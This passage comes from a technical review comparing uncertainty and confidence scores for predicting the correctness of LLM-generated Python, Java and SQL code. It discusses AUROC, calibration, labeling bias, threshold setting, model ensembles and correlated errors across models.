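| P(True) | 0.798 | 0.604 | 0.719 |
| CodeBLEU consistency | 0.783 | 0.672 | not supported |
| Minimum token negentropy | 0.776 | 0.651 | 0.676 |
| Cosine similarity | 0.755 | 0.625 | 0.700 |
| Length-normalized sequence probability | 0.704 | 0.597 | 0.613 |
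| Verbalized confidence | 0.703 | 0.595 | 0.641 |

Functional entropy's average performance falls by 0.18 from Python to Java, more than that of minimum token negentropy (0.13) or CodeBLEU consistency (0.11). On Java, functional entropy is no better on average than CodeBLEU consistency, which needs no judge. The Java averages don't support Bouchard and colleagues' claim that the functional scores are more robust to differences between languages.

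How well a score works also depends on which model generated the code. P(True) did well for GPT-4o in all three languages, but its AUROC for Gemini 2.5 Flash was only 0.529 on Java. A higher pass rate doesn't reliably make a model's errors easier or harder to predict. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash both solved 45% of the SQL problems, yet functional entropy had an AUROC of 0.745 for Pro and 0.674 for Flash.

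### How large a lead has to be

Several of these leads are too small to mean anything. Hanley and McNeil's formula approximates the standard error of an AUROC of *A* from $n_+$ correct and $n_-$ incorrect programs:

$$\text{SE}^2 = \frac{A(1-A) + (n_+ - 1)(Q_1 - A^2) + (n_- - 1)(Q_2 - A^2)}{n_+\,n_-}, \qquad Q_1 = \frac{A}{2-A}, \quad Q_2 = \frac{2A^2}{1+A}$$

Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote about 205 correct and 181 incorrect Java programs, so the standard error of its best AUROC is 0.027. On SQL the standard errors are about 0.033. On Python, which has 1,055 problems, the functional scores have standard errors between 0.011 and 0.017.

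Two scores computed on the same programs tend to rise and fall together when the set of problems changes, so the difference between them is less uncertain than if they came from separate studies. If both have a standard error of 0.03 and their errors correlate at 0.5, the difference also has a standard error of 0.03. At a correlation of 0.8, it is 0.019. A lead of 0.003 or 0.004 is too small to rank the scores in either case.

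Bouchard and colleagues give no intervals for the differences between scores. In a similar study, *What Predicts Correctness in Text-to-SQL?*, Richardson (2026) resampled 800 database questions 2,000 times to get 95% intervals for the difference between two scores. The interval was about ±0.02 when comparing token probability with agreement between samples, and about ±0.04 when one score came from a model that judged the query. The benchmarks in the common test bed are smaller, so the same intervals would widen to roughly ±0.03 to ±0.06 on Java and ±0.04 to ±0.07 on SQL.

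By that standard, the functional family has one clear lead outside Python, 0.105 for GPT-4o-mini on SQL. Its other leads on Java and SQL range from 0.003 to 0.037. The exceptions are no clearer than these. P(True) leads by 0.040 for GPT-4o on SQL, and the margins in the two Flash-Lite exceptions are 0.004 each. CodeBLEU's lead of 0.062 over the best functional score for Gemini 2.5 Flash on Java is borderline.

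The Python result is stronger. The leads for Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4o-mini exceed 0.07, and those for Flash-Lite and GPT-4o are about two standard errors. Only Gemini 2.5 Pro, which wrote about 95 wrong programs, has a lead that could easily be due to chance, at 0.014.

Functional entropy beat minimum token negentropy, the strongest score from a single run, in 14 of the 15 pairs of language and model. The average gain was 0.08 on both Python and SQL and 0.02 on Java. The pairs share problems, so they are not independent trials.

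### Calibration gives a different order

Bouchard and colleagues' tables only partly support their description of the functional scores as the best calibrated in most settings. A functional score has the lowest ECE in 7 of the 15 pairs (4 on Python and 3 on SQL) and the best Brier score in 9, counting one tie. No functional score is best on Java by either measure; the leaders there are CodeBLEU consistency and minimum token negentropy.

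Comparing the Brier scores with the pass rates shows where functional entropy works as a probability without rescaling. The table gives its approximate skill score, where zero means it does no better than predicting the pass rate for every program.

| Generator | Python | Java | SQL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | −0.27 | −0.10 | 0.13 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.19 | −0.14 | −0.05 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 0.34 | −0.09 | 0.08 |
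| GPT-4o | 0.38 | 0.01 | 0.11 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.39 | −0.03 | 0.22 |

The raw score is a useful probability for three generators on Python, but on Java it is a worse predictor than the pass rate for four of the five generators. The choice of score within the family also matters. For Gemini 2.5 Pro on Python, functional sets confidence has a skill score of about 0.11, while entropy has −0.27 on the same programs. Both scores use the same groups, but entropy penalizes small amounts of disagreement more heavily, and this generator is nearly always right.

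Length-normalized sequence probability has the lowest ECE in the study, 0.015 for Gemini 2.5 Pro on Python, but its AUROC there is only 0.580, so it barely ranks correct programs above incorrect ones. The model passes 91% of the Python problems, and its average token probability happens to be close to 0.91. On Java and SQL, where the pass rates are 53% and 45%, the ECE of the same score rises to 0.435 and 0.521.

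P(True) for GPT-4o on SQL ranks queries well but overstates the chance that they are correct. Its AUROC of 0.818 is the highest for that generator, but its ECE is 0.323 and its skill score is about −0.28. Reviewers could still use it to sort queries for review.

Labeled programs can be used to correct poor calibration. In *Confidence Estimation for Error Detection in Text-to-SQL Systems*, Somov and Tutubalina (2025) found that isotonic regression gave better Brier scores than Platt scaling for every text-to-SQL model they tried. Isotonic regression fits a rising step function to the labels instead of an S-shaped curve, which makes it more flexible but more likely to overfit when labels are scarce. They also found that some models that were worse at generating SQL were better calibrated.

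### Language or benchmark?

Bouchard and colleagues offer a hypothesis for each language. Python may be easiest because generators were trained on more of it and because its solutions vary more. Java's class declarations and type annotations may limit how much samples differ. SQL's narrow syntax may lead generators to assign high probability to every token, right or wrong.

The judge found fewer distinct groups per problem on Java than on Python or SQL. But simple tasks would also produce fewer groups, and each language in the study has its own benchmark, so the difference could equally come from the problem sets.

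The Java pass rates suggest a problem with the benchmark. On Python, Gemini 2.5 Pro solved 91% of the problems and GPT-4o-mini solved 51%. On Java, Gemini 2.5 Pro solved 53% and GPT-4o-mini 56%, and all five generators solved between 48% and 57%. Models that differ this much in skill should not fail about equally often unless many of the failures have little to do with skill. Unclear tasks and faulty tests would cause such failures, and some of the Java prompts lack information that the hidden tests rely on.

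Failures of that kind pull every AUROC toward 0.5. Suppose a share *u* of the failing programs are reasonable answers to unclear tasks, with scores that look like those of passing programs. If the AUROC would otherwise be *A*, the measured value is

$$\text{AUROC}_{\text{measured}} = (1-u)\,A + \tfrac{1}{2}\,u$$

With *A* = 0.85, about the Python average of functional entropy, and *u* = 0.5, the result is 0.675. The actual Java average is 0.674. If half of the Java failures were of this kind, that would be enough to explain the whole gap, though the match doesn't prove that they are. Such failures would also explain why every score in the table of averages does worst on Java.

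The original Python versions of these problems also produce low pass rates and weak rankings. In *Code Is More Than Text*, five open-weight models passed between 52% and 58% of 500 problems from MBPP, the source of most of the Java problems. The same models passed 16% to 32% of interview-level APPS problems. On MBPP, the two scores that compare samples with CodeBLEU had AUROCs of 0.53 to 0.66, no better than CodeBLEU consistency on Java.

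Changing the problem set within one language can change a score's AUROC as much as changing the language did in the common test bed. For Qwen3-Coder-30B, Top-5 token entropy had an AUROC of 0.807 on introductory APPS problems and 0.599 on MBPP, both in Python. One likely reason is that the sets differ in their mix of difficulty. Any score that tracks difficulty does better on a set that runs from trivial to very hard problems. LiveCodeBench is such a set, which may account for some of Python's high figures.

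The hypothesis about SQL fits only some generators. An average score can differ from the pass rate by no more than the ECE, so it can be no higher than the pass rate plus the ECE. For sequence probability on SQL, that sum is 0.97 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash, as one would expect if nearly every query had a very high average token probability. For GPT-4o the sum is only 0.71, so its average token probability was at most 0.71. The two Gemini models also reason before they write, which could raise their token probabilities in any language.

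### The same problems in several languages

HumanEval-X is a better control because it has the HumanEval problems in several languages. *Code Is More Than Text* tested Qwen3-Coder-30B on four of those languages. The table also includes the model's results on the original Python problems.

| Score | Python | C++ | Java | Go | JavaScript |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top-5 token entropy | 0.591 | 0.648 | 0.690 | 0.673 | 0.625 |
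| Largest single entropy | 0.678 | 0.649 | 0.679 | 0.660 | 0.612 |
| Mean token entropy | 0.581 | 0.543 | 0.624 | 0.510 | 0.582 |
| CodeBLEU consistency | 0.705 | 0.581 | 0.682 | 0.651 | 0.583 |

Among the four added languages, Java has the highest AUROC for every score shown. JavaScript, which has much less boilerplate, is lowest for two of the four scores and nearly lowest for CodeBLEU. This ranking is evidence against the idea that rigid syntax makes correctness harder to predict.

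The differences are small compared with the uncertainty. With 164 problems, the standard error of an AUROC near 0.69 is at least 0.04, even if half the programs fail. It rises to about 0.09 for Python, where the model failed only nine problems. The experiment can't establish that Java is easier than the other languages, but it gives no evidence that Java is harder.

Top-5 entropy, which uses only the least certain tokens, also beat mean entropy in all four added languages, by 0.04 to 0.16. It beat CodeBLEU consistency in all four too, though only by 0.008 on Java. The experiment did not include running the programs or an equivalence judge, so it doesn't show whether functional scores keep their Python advantage in other languages when the problems stay the same.

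### Text-to-SQL studies disagree about the order

SQL has its own, larger literature, mostly on Spider and BIRD, two sets of questions about databases. BIRD's queries are longer and harder. Three studies include GPT-4o-mini as a generator, so their results can be compared side by side. In the table, agreement means functional entropy for Bouchard and colleagues, who never run the queries. For the other studies, it means the share of samples with the same query result. Entezari Maleki, Pourreza and Rafiei (2025), in *Confidence Estimation for Text-to-SQL in Large Language Models*, name GPT-4o in their description of the set-up but GPT-4o-mini in their results.

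| Study and benchmark | Questions | Agreement | Average token probability | Model judges its own query |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bouchard and colleagues, LiveSQLBench | 270 | 0.840 | 0.678 | 0.687 |
| Entezari Maleki and colleagues, Spider | 1,034 | 0.718 | 0.684 | 0.573 |
| Entezari Maleki and colleagues, BIRD | 1,533 | 0.763 | 0.752 | 0.595 |
| Richardson, BIRD | 800 | 0.613 | 0.669 | 0.724 |

On BIRD, the last two studies rank the three scores in opposite orders, even though they use the same generator. Differences in set-up probably explain much of this. Richardson scored the most common query among eight samples, which removes many of the odd answers that low agreement would have revealed. Richardson also used the judge's probability of "YES" as a continuous score, whereas Entezari Maleki and colleagues' self-check appears to record only true or false, which would produce many ties.

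Entezari Maleki and colleagues got their best results from a token-probability score adapted to SQL. It ignores tokens that can't affect the result, such as optional keywords and extra spaces. It also adds the probabilities of alternatives that mean the same thing, such as `select` and `SELECT`, or two columns listed in either order where the order doesn't matter. A generator therefore no longer looks uncertain about the query when its probability is split only between equivalent alternatives.

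For GPT-4o-mini, this score had an AUROC of 0.799 on Spider and 0.831 on BIRD, well above agreement between query results. Skipping uninformative tokens helped most, and without that step the AUROC for GPT-3.5 on BIRD fell by 5.7%. The paper also reports the GPT-3.5 figure of 79.06 from its main results as the result of adding execution feedback, so running the queries may have contributed to the size of the lead.

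In their results, the best way to combine token probabilities depends on the benchmark. For all four generators, multiplying them worked better than averaging on Spider but worse on BIRD. Multiplying penalizes longer queries. Most Spider queries are short, and a long one may be harder, so the penalty helps. Nearly all BIRD queries are long, so the penalty mostly adds noise.

These figures count against the idea that token probabilities carry little information in SQL because of its syntax. Earlier work by Ramachandran and Sarawagi also counts against it. According to *Calibrated Confidence Estimation for Tabular Question Answering* (2026), they found that rescaled sequence probabilities beat prompts asking the model to check itself. The near-chance results for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash may be due more to those generators than to SQL.

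Richardson found that agreement between the texts of the queries predicted correctness better than agreement between their results (0.675 versus 0.613). Different wrong queries can return the same result, such as an empty table or a zero, and so be counted as agreeing. Identical text may also indicate an easy question with only one natural query.

Both kinds of agreement miss errors that every sample shares. Richardson split the BIRD questions into 225 that need heavier logic, such as ratios or nested queries, and 575 simpler ones. Text agreement had an AUROC of 0.690 on the harder group and 0.638 on the simpler one, because on simple questions the samples were often unanimous and wrong. A GPT-4o judge scored 0.763 on the harder group and 0.755 on the simpler one.

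With a newer generator, GPT-5.1, the better score depended on the benchmark. Venkat and Anjali (2026), in *Does a Governed Confidence Score Know When a Text-to-SQL Answer Is Right?*, had the model answer every BIRD and Spider question five times. In two runs on BIRD, the share of answers that matched the one shown had an AUROC of 0.721 and 0.739, compared with 0.715 and 0.689 for GPT-5.1's own estimate of the chance that the answer was right. On Spider, the model's estimate did better, with 0.805 compared with 0.749. Venkat and Anjali founded the company whose system they tested, but they report many results that count against its original design.

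Venkat and Anjali's study also helps explain why the equivalence rate did worse than functional entropy for all five generators on SQL in the common test bed. They computed both kinds of score from query results, without a judge. Under strict matching, the share of results that agreed with the shown answer outperformed entropy by 0.006 to 0.019. This supports the earlier suggestion that the equivalence rate did worse in the test bed because the judge wrongly split equivalent queries.

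### Labels can reverse the order

In Venkat and Anjali's study, the ranking of the scores depends on how answers are labelled as correct. The AUROCs above use labels from GPT-5.4, which compared each answer with the reference and could overrule it. Under the benchmarks' own rule, which requires identical results, the GPT-5.1 judge scored below agreement in every evaluation. On Spider, the judge scored 0.805 and agreement 0.749 with GPT-5.4's labels, but 0.605 and 0.639 under the benchmark's rule.

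Each set of labels has its own bias. Requiring identical results marks answers wrong if they give a name instead of an ID, or 0.83 instead of 83%. A labeler from the same company as the judge may assess answers in similar ways, which could inflate the judge's score. The labeling set-up also matters. Measured accuracy on the same set of BIRD answers was 72.9% with the first version and 82.6% with the second.

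Labels can also favor a score that comes from the same source. Liu, Qiao and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Against Which Oracle?*, sampled fifty queries for each of 508 questions. They grouped the queries by result, once using the benchmark's single database and once using a test suite of several databases, which separates queries that agree only by luck. They then used each source to label the answers. In all 16 combinations of agreement score and generator, the score looked better when the labels came from the same source as the groups.

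As a check, two SQL experts labeled output from two of the generators without seeing either existing set of labels. Grouping with the test suite raised the AUROC by about 0.09 over grouping with the single database when measured against the suite's own labels. Against the experts' labels, the gain was 0.07 for one generator and 0.015 for the other.

The experts often disagreed with the test suite. For one generator, they judged 17.7% of the accepted answers wrong, but only 36.8% of the rejected ones. A score that matched the experts exactly, giving 0 to the answers they judged wrong and 1 to the rest, would give 1 to 82% of the accepted answers and 63% of the rejected ones. Its AUROC against the suite's labels would be only about 0.60. An AUROC in the 0.60s on such a benchmark may therefore reflect the labels as much as the score.

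The functional scores of Bouchard and colleagues avoid this circularity because a judge groups the queries by reading them, while the labels come from comparing outputs. Their SQL labels still depend on one reference solution per question. Liu and colleagues estimate that 17.5% of the questions in their own study have a defective reference query. LiveSQLBench, which Bouchard and colleagues use, is newer and may be cleaner, but their study includes no expert check of its reference queries.

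### Combining scores

If token probabilities and samples carry different information, a combination should beat both. Bouchard and colleagues tried this with hybrid scores. One averages the length-normalized sequence probability over the original response and all ten samples:

$$\text{MCSP} = \frac{1}{m+1}\Big(\text{LNSP}(y) + \sum_{j=1}^{m}\text{LNSP}(\tilde{y}_j)\Big)$$

Another, CoCoA, multiplies the sequence probability of the original response by the cosine similarity of the samples:

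$$\text{CoCoA}(y) = \text{LNSP}(y)\cdot\text{NCS}(y)$$

Averaging over samples helped in some settings. For GPT-4o, it raised the AUROC of sequence probability from 0.729 to 0.821 on Python and from 0.646 to 0.748 on SQL. On Java, it lowered the AUROC for three generators and made almost no difference for the other two. CoCoA did better than cosine similarity alone in seven pairs and worse in seven.

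Neither score came first for any pair of language and model. One hybrid, the weighted version of functional entropy, was narrowly ahead for GPT-4o-mini on Java in Bouchard and colleagues' tables, although they say that no hybrid came first for any pair.

Combining scores carelessly can leave a ranking little better than chance. The system that Venkat and Anjali audited took the lower of an agreement score, which compared samples, and a checklist score, which dropped to zero if the answer contained any unsupported claim. On Spider, agreement alone had an AUROC of 0.725, while the combined score had an AUROC of 0.565. Many of the unsupported claims were in the commentary around a correct result, so those correct answers received a combined score of zero.

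A simple average of agreement and GPT-5.1's estimate had a higher AUROC than either score alone, at 0.837 on Spider and about 0.77 on both BIRD runs, although the gain shrank under the benchmarks' own labels. Richardson combined judges from two companies, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.6, whose scores correlated at only 0.43. Together they had an AUROC of 0.822, against 0.770 and 0.776 separately, and an ECE of 0.03 after fitting on labeled queries. But adding text agreement to the GPT-4o judge lowered its AUROC to 0.754.

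### A strong judge against a weak self-assessor

The shared test bed gives the functional scores an advantage over self-assessment. Gemini 2.5 Flash judges equivalence for every generator, while P(True) and verbalized confidence rely on the generator itself. For code written by GPT-4o-mini, the functional scores therefore relied on a stronger model than P(True) did.

The judge-swap experiment removes that advantage for one generator, GPT-4o-mini, by having it judge the equivalence of its own programs. The AUROC of functional entropy was still 0.08 higher than that of the model's best self-assessment on Python and 0.09 higher on SQL.

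The common test bed does not include a strong outside model that judges correctness directly. Richardson's results suggest that such a judge would be competitive with the other scores. On GPT-4o-mini's queries, replacing GPT-4o-mini with GPT-4o as the judge raised the AUROC from 0.724 to 0.770. The judge probably has to be at least as strong as the generator, since the GPT-4o-mini judge reached only 0.677 when GPT-4.1-mini wrote the queries.

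Smaller judges trained for the task work well only on databases they saw in training. Richardson fine-tuned several models on 6,400 labeled queries. The models scored 0.77 to 0.80 on databases they had seen and about 0.66 on new ones, where GPT-4o averaged 0.71 without fine-tuning.

None of these SQL studies tests functional entropy with an equivalence judge, so the evidence for it still comes mainly from the team that devised it. That team tested closed models that newer ones have since surpassed. Agreement between samples may also become less useful as generators improve, as the incoherence results for Claude 4 Opus suggest.

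## Choosing a score, setting a threshold and catching shared errors

The choice of score depends mostly on what a team can run and afford. A team with good tests and a safe place to run code should run the tests. Bouchard and colleagues recommend this over their own scores.

A team with a sandbox but no trusted tests can still learn more by running programs than by reading them. With ten samples, He and colleagues' DSDE is the best-supported choice, because it did well on Python contest problems and scores the chosen program rather than the whole set of samples. If the team can generate only one program, it can run that program on tests the generator writes, as in *Code Is More Than Text*. These studies used different generators and problems from those of Bouchard and colleagues, so they don't prove that running code beats an equivalence judge by any particular margin.

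Extra test inputs improve prediction and add little running time. When Ren and colleagues raised the number of inputs per problem from 4 to 20, Code-MUE's average AUROC rose from 0.68 to 0.78 and its total running time increased by 4%.

For a team that has no sandbox but can afford several samples, functional entropy is the score best supported by the evidence. It clearly leads on Python and probably leads on SQL. On Java, CodeBLEU consistency does about as well and needs no judge. Entropy describes the whole set of samples, so a team that uses it should return a program from the largest group, even if the original response is in another one.

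If sampling is too slow or expensive, token probabilities are the next option. Minimum token negentropy was the best of the five token-probability scores in 12 of the 15 generator-benchmark pairs that Bouchard and colleagues tested. Teams with open-weight models should also test Top-5 entropy, but on their own model, because its results varied widely within one model family.

A team with neither samples nor token probabilities has to ask a model whether the code is correct. The generator's stated confidence predicts correctness poorly, and Richardson's SQL results suggest that a stronger, separate model would do better.

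None of these scores can make up for a weak generator. Functional entropy was very good at ranking GPT-4o-mini's SQL queries, but 79% of the queries were wrong, so most would still need review or replacement. Bouchard and colleagues advise changing the model in such cases.

### What samples and judging cost

With ten samples, the equivalence rate takes 10 judge calls per prompt and grouping takes 10 to 55. The judge's answer is only a word or two, so nearly all of its cost comes from reading the programs. Bouchard and colleagues report these average costs per prompt, with Gemini 2.5 Flash as the judge:

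| Generator and language | One response | Ten samples | Judging |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, Python | $0.004 | $0.036 | $0.002 to $0.010 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, Python | $0.009 | $0.073 | $0.005 to $0.025 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, Python | $0.001 | $0.005 | $0.009 to $0.050 |
| GPT-4o, SQL | $0.041 | $0.406 | $0.003 to $0.016 |

A scored Python program from GPT-4o therefore costs roughly 10 to 13 times as much as an unscored one, and most of the difference comes from sampling. Bouchard and colleagues call the judging cost modest, which is true for expensive generators, but for Flash-Lite on Python, judging costs about two to ten times as much as the samples. A team with a cheap generator could save more by switching to a cheaper judge than by drawing fewer samples, and Flash-Lite did about as well as Flash as a judge.

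Using five samples instead of ten halves the compute needed for sampling. The equivalence rate then needs 5 judge calls, and grouping needs at most 15. In most settings, the AUROC is only 0.01 to 0.02 lower than with ten samples. The main exception is the equivalence rate on SQL, which was still improving at ten samples for some generators. With five samples, the equivalence rate can also take only six values instead of eleven, which leaves fewer possible thresholds.

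### Setting the threshold on local data

To set a threshold, a team collects programs that the generator has written for the team's own kind of work, labels each one correct or incorrect using tests or careful review, and scores them all. For each possible threshold, it then calculates what share of the programs it would accept and what share of those would be wrong. Plotting the two shares against each other gives a risk-coverage curve. Ren and colleagues drew such curves for eight models on HumanEval and found that withholding the most uncertain 10% to 20% of cases sharply lowered the error rate.

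Suppose a team labels 200 programs, of which 60 are wrong, and scores them by the equivalence rate with five samples.

| Accept if the score is at least | Accepted | Wrong among them | Error rate | Share accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 80 | 4 | 5.0% | 40% |
| 0.8 | 120 | 10 | 8.3% | 60% |
| 0.6 | 150 | 20 | 13.3% | 75% |
| 0.4 | 170 | 32 | 18.8% | 85% |
| 0.2 | 185 | 45 | 24.3% | 92.5% |
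| 0 | 200 | 60 | 30.0% | 100% |

If the team can tolerate a 10% error rate, it would set the threshold at 0.8, accept 60% of the code and review the rest. But that limit applies to the average across all accepted code. Lowering the threshold from 1.0 to 0.8 adds 40 programs, of which 6 (15%) are wrong. If a bug costs ten times as much as a review, the team should review those 40 too and accept only programs that score 1.0. A limit on the average error suits a team that has promised a certain overall quality, but a team that wants to minimize its total cost should look at the error rate at each score level.

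Two hundred labels are also too few to confirm that the error rate is below 10%. Ten errors in 120 accepted programs are compatible with a true error rate of about 5% to 15%. To show with 95% confidence that the true rate is below 10% when the observed rate is 8.3%, the team would need about 1,060 accepted programs, which means labeling nearly 1,800. It should also check the threshold on programs not used to choose it. The labeled programs have to resemble the ones the score will be used on, but code that already has tests may be simpler than code that doesn't.

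A threshold can fail after a change of model even if the score separates right from wrong as well as before. If a share *r* of all programs is correct, and the threshold accepts a share *a* of the correct programs and *f* of the wrong ones, the error rate among accepted programs is

$$\text{error} = \frac{f(1-r)}{f(1-r) + a\,r}$$

In the example, *r* is 0.70, and the threshold of 0.8 accepts 79% of the correct programs and 17% of the wrong ones. If the team moves to a language in which the generator is right only 30% of the time, and *a* and *f* stay the same, the error rate rises from 8% to 33%. A drop in *r* of this size is realistic, since Gemini 2.5 Pro's pass rate on SQL in the common test bed was about half its rate on Python. In practice *a* and *f* will change too, so a team should redraw the curve and refit any Platt scaling whenever it changes the generator, the judge, the language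 or the kind of task.

### The error that every sample shares

Scores that compare samples give the highest confidence when all the samples agree, even if they are all wrong. Problem 163 in HumanEval asks for the even digits between two integers, but DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B repeatedly wrote programs that return the even integers. There are no even digits between 10 and 14, because a digit is at most 9, but these programs return 10, 12 and 14. Ren and colleagues found an uncertainty of only 0.0485, although none of the samples passed.

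They suspect that requests for even integers in a range are far more common in the training data. An example in the prompt, with the bounds 2 and 8, fits both readings, so it would not have corrected the mistake. More samples, a better judge or more test inputs would not have helped either, because the programs behave alike. Catching the error requires information from outside the samples, such as a trusted example, a person's reading of the task, or output from a model that interprets the task differently.

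To, Nguyen and Bui (2023), in *Functional Overlap Reranking for Neural Code Generation*, measured how often wrong programs agreed with each other in six older models. They drew 100 samples for each HumanEval problem and grouped the programs by their outputs on test inputs that the model had written. About 9% of all pairs of samples for the same problem were both wrong and in the same group. Among pairs in the same group, 26% were both wrong.

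WizardCoder-34B, the strongest of the six models, wrote fewer wrong programs than StarCoder, but its wrong programs agreed with each other more often. It was wrong 40% of the time, so both programs were wrong in at most 40% of its pairs. In 9.9% of all its pairs, both programs were wrong and agreed, so at least about a quarter of the pairs in which both were wrong agreed. StarCoder was wrong 67% of the time, and similar reasoning puts its share between 8% and 12%.

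To and colleagues also tried to pick the best sample by agreement and model-written tests. WizardCoder-34B's pass rate rose from 60% with a random pick to 75% with this method, but Claude 3 Opus's rose only from 78% to 79% because its samples hardly differed. Valentin and colleagues saw a similar limit with Claude 4 Opus.

### Adding samples from a second model

If each model has its own habitual mistakes, a second model should break up false agreement. Wei and colleagues built a score on this idea, Ensemble Semantic Entropy. They draw twelve programs per problem, six from each of two models, and group them by their outputs on inputs written by a language model. If $p_\ell(c)$ is the share of model *ℓ*'s probability in group *c*, the score averages the shares over the *L* models and takes the entropy:

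$$\bar p(c) = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{\ell=1}^{L} p_\ell(c), \qquad \text{ESE} = -\sum_{c}\bar p(c)\,\ln \bar p(c)$$

The combined entropy equals the average entropy within each model plus a term for disagreement between the models. Suppose two models each write six programs, and each model's programs all behave alike, so each model's own entropy is 0. The combined entropy is also 0 if both models' programs behave the same way, but ln 2, or about 0.69, if they don't. The score doesn't show which model is wrong, so a weak second model can also cast doubt on correct programs.

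Wei and colleagues first checked how often false agreement occurs on easy LiveCodeBench problems where at least three of six programs were wrong. When one model wrote all six programs, five or more shared the same wrong behavior on 31% of these problems for GLM4-9B and 49% for Qwen3-8B. When each model wrote three, the figure was 6%. This drop overstates how different the models' errors are, because a problem qualifies even if one model is wrong all three times and the other is right all three times, in which case five programs cannot share a wrong behavior.

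The more useful test is how much correct code the score accepts when the share of wrong code accepted is strictly limited. Wei and colleagues set thresholds that accept 5% or 10% of the wrong programs. The table gives the share of correct programs accepted at each threshold, with twelve samples in every case.

| Generator | Partner | Alone, 5% limit | With partner, 5% limit | Alone, 10% limit | With partner, 10% limit |
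|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | GLM4-9B | 40% | 72% | 62% | 79% |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | Qwen3-8B | 18% | 49% | 36% | 77% |
| gpt-oss-20B | Qwen3-Coder-30B | 41% | 60% | 81% | 87% |

These are large gains for the same number of samples. The paper's headline figure, a 53.4% improvement in accuracy, is relative and comes from the best of the three cases, where the share of correct decisions rose from 41% to 63%. Part of the gain may come from the programs rather than the score, because the system returns a program from the largest group, and adding a partner also changes which program it judges.

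When Qwen3-Coder-30B or gpt-oss-20B is used alone, raising the limit on wrong programs accepted from 5% to 10% almost exactly doubles the share of correct programs accepted. This would happen if at least 10% of the wrong programs came from unanimous samples and so tied for the highest confidence. No threshold could then accept only 5% of the wrong programs. The figure reported for that limit would be an interpolation, which a team could match only by choosing among the tied programs at random. A second model helps by breaking such ties.

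As Wei and colleagues expected, adding samples from a second model strengthened the correlation with correctness less when both models came from the same family. But the largest gain at the 10% limit came from pairing two Qwen models. The strongest models gained little. For example, adding samples from gpt-oss-20B left the correlation for gpt-oss-120B at about −0.67.

### Passing hard problems to a larger model

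A low score doesn't have to mean a human review. In a second experiment, Wei and colleagues used the score to decide when a larger model should take over. Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-Coder-30B each write five programs, which they may repair using the few public tests that come with a contest problem. If λ is the share of programs that then pass the public tests and *û* is the ensemble entropy of those programs, scaled to run from 0 to 1, the system computes

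$$S = 0.5\,\lambda - 0.5\,\hat u$$

If *S* is at least 0.3, it returns a program from the largest group. Otherwise it draws 15 samples from a larger model, Qwen3-Coder-485B. This solved 86.1% of the problems and used 65% less computation than always drawing 20 samples from the larger model and repairing them, which solved 87.7%.

The threshold controls the trade. Compute is in millions of teraFLOPs, where one teraFLOP is a trillion arithmetic operations.

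| Threshold | Problems kept by the small models | Pass rate on those | Pass rate overall | Compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 81.0% | 81.8% | 79.2% | 1.90 |
| 0.3 | 69.8% | 92.1% | 86.1% | 2.47 |
| 0.4 | 61.6% | 93.3% | 86.5% | 2.92 |
| 0.5 | 55.3% | 94.7% | 86.7% | 3.25 |

The differences between rows show that programs scoring between 0.2 and 0.3 passed only about 18% of the time, compared with 83% for those scoring between 0.3 and 0.4. A team that set its threshold slightly too low would lose most of the benefit, and the best threshold could easily differ on other problems.

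The system also relies on some trusted tests. The overall pass rate fell to 79.0% with entropy alone as the signal, and to 68.8% with the public tests alone.

Since *S* can't exceed 0.5, the last row contains only problems on which all ten programs passed the public tests and behaved alike. Even so, 5.3% of the programs returned for these problems failed the hidden tests. In some cases the generated inputs may have missed a difference between the programs. In the rest, both models made the same mistake.

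### Do models from different makers err independently?

Different models don't fail independently, although their errors overlap less than those of samples from one model. Programs written by different people also share errors. In N-version programming, several teams write the same program separately, and a majority vote decides the output. In 1986 John Knight and Nancy Leveson had 27 programmers write a missile-launch decision program and found that the versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent.

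Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with five coding agents and 23 models, mostly from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. They had 48 programs that passed an entry test and ran each on a million random inputs. At least two programs failed on 429 of the inputs, compared with about 115 expected if the programs failed independently. Of the 158 pairs of programs from different agents in which both programs failed at least once, 87 failed on exactly the same inputs.

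The main cause was a geometry error. The task requires checking whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, which means finding the smallest circle that contains them. Many programs instead computed the circle that passes through all three points, which is much larger than necessary when the triangle is long and flat. Agents from different makers made this error in Python, Rust and Pascal.

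Voting still reduced the average number of failures, from 387 for a single program to 131 for a vote of three. But over half of the single-program average came from one very bad program, which any vote would override. The counts are consistent with 18 of the 48 programs sharing the geometry mistake and failing on the same 419 inputs. A vote of three would then be wrong on those inputs whenever it included at least two of the 18, as 31% of all possible trios do. The shared mistake would also be hard to find by comparing outputs, because a thousand random inputs would include one of the 419 only about a third of the time.

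*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) gives broader evidence, from 12 models, 224 contest problems and five programming languages. On ordinary inputs, 66% of pairs of faulty programs failed the same tests significantly more often than chance would predict, and on edge cases 72% did. A vote among five programs raised the share of problems solved from 88% to 91%. Voting achieved 44% of the gain that independent errors would have allowed when the programs came from different models, compared with 24% when they came from one model. Varying the programming language helped less than varying the model, and varying the prompt hardly helped.

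Results depended strongly on which models were paired. The least correlated pair, gpt-oss-120B and Gemini 2.0 Flash, achieved 69% of the possible gain with five programs, while voting with one pair of weak models did worse than not voting. No pair beat the best single model, which solved 98% of the problems for which its programs were entered.

These figures probably overstate the problem for confidence scores. Nogueira and colleagues count two programs as failing together when both fail the same test, even if their outputs differ. An agreement score would count those outputs as disagreeing. Their baseline also treats all tests as equally hard, so some of the overlap is due only to the difficulty of the tests. On the other hand, when they inspected about 650 faulty programs, they found that different patterns of failure often had the same cause.

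Studies of multiple-choice questions find even more overlap in errors. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time, and a vote of 15 models scored 84%, while the best single model scored 91%. These rates don't carry over to code, because a program can be wrong in many more ways than a multiple-choice answer.

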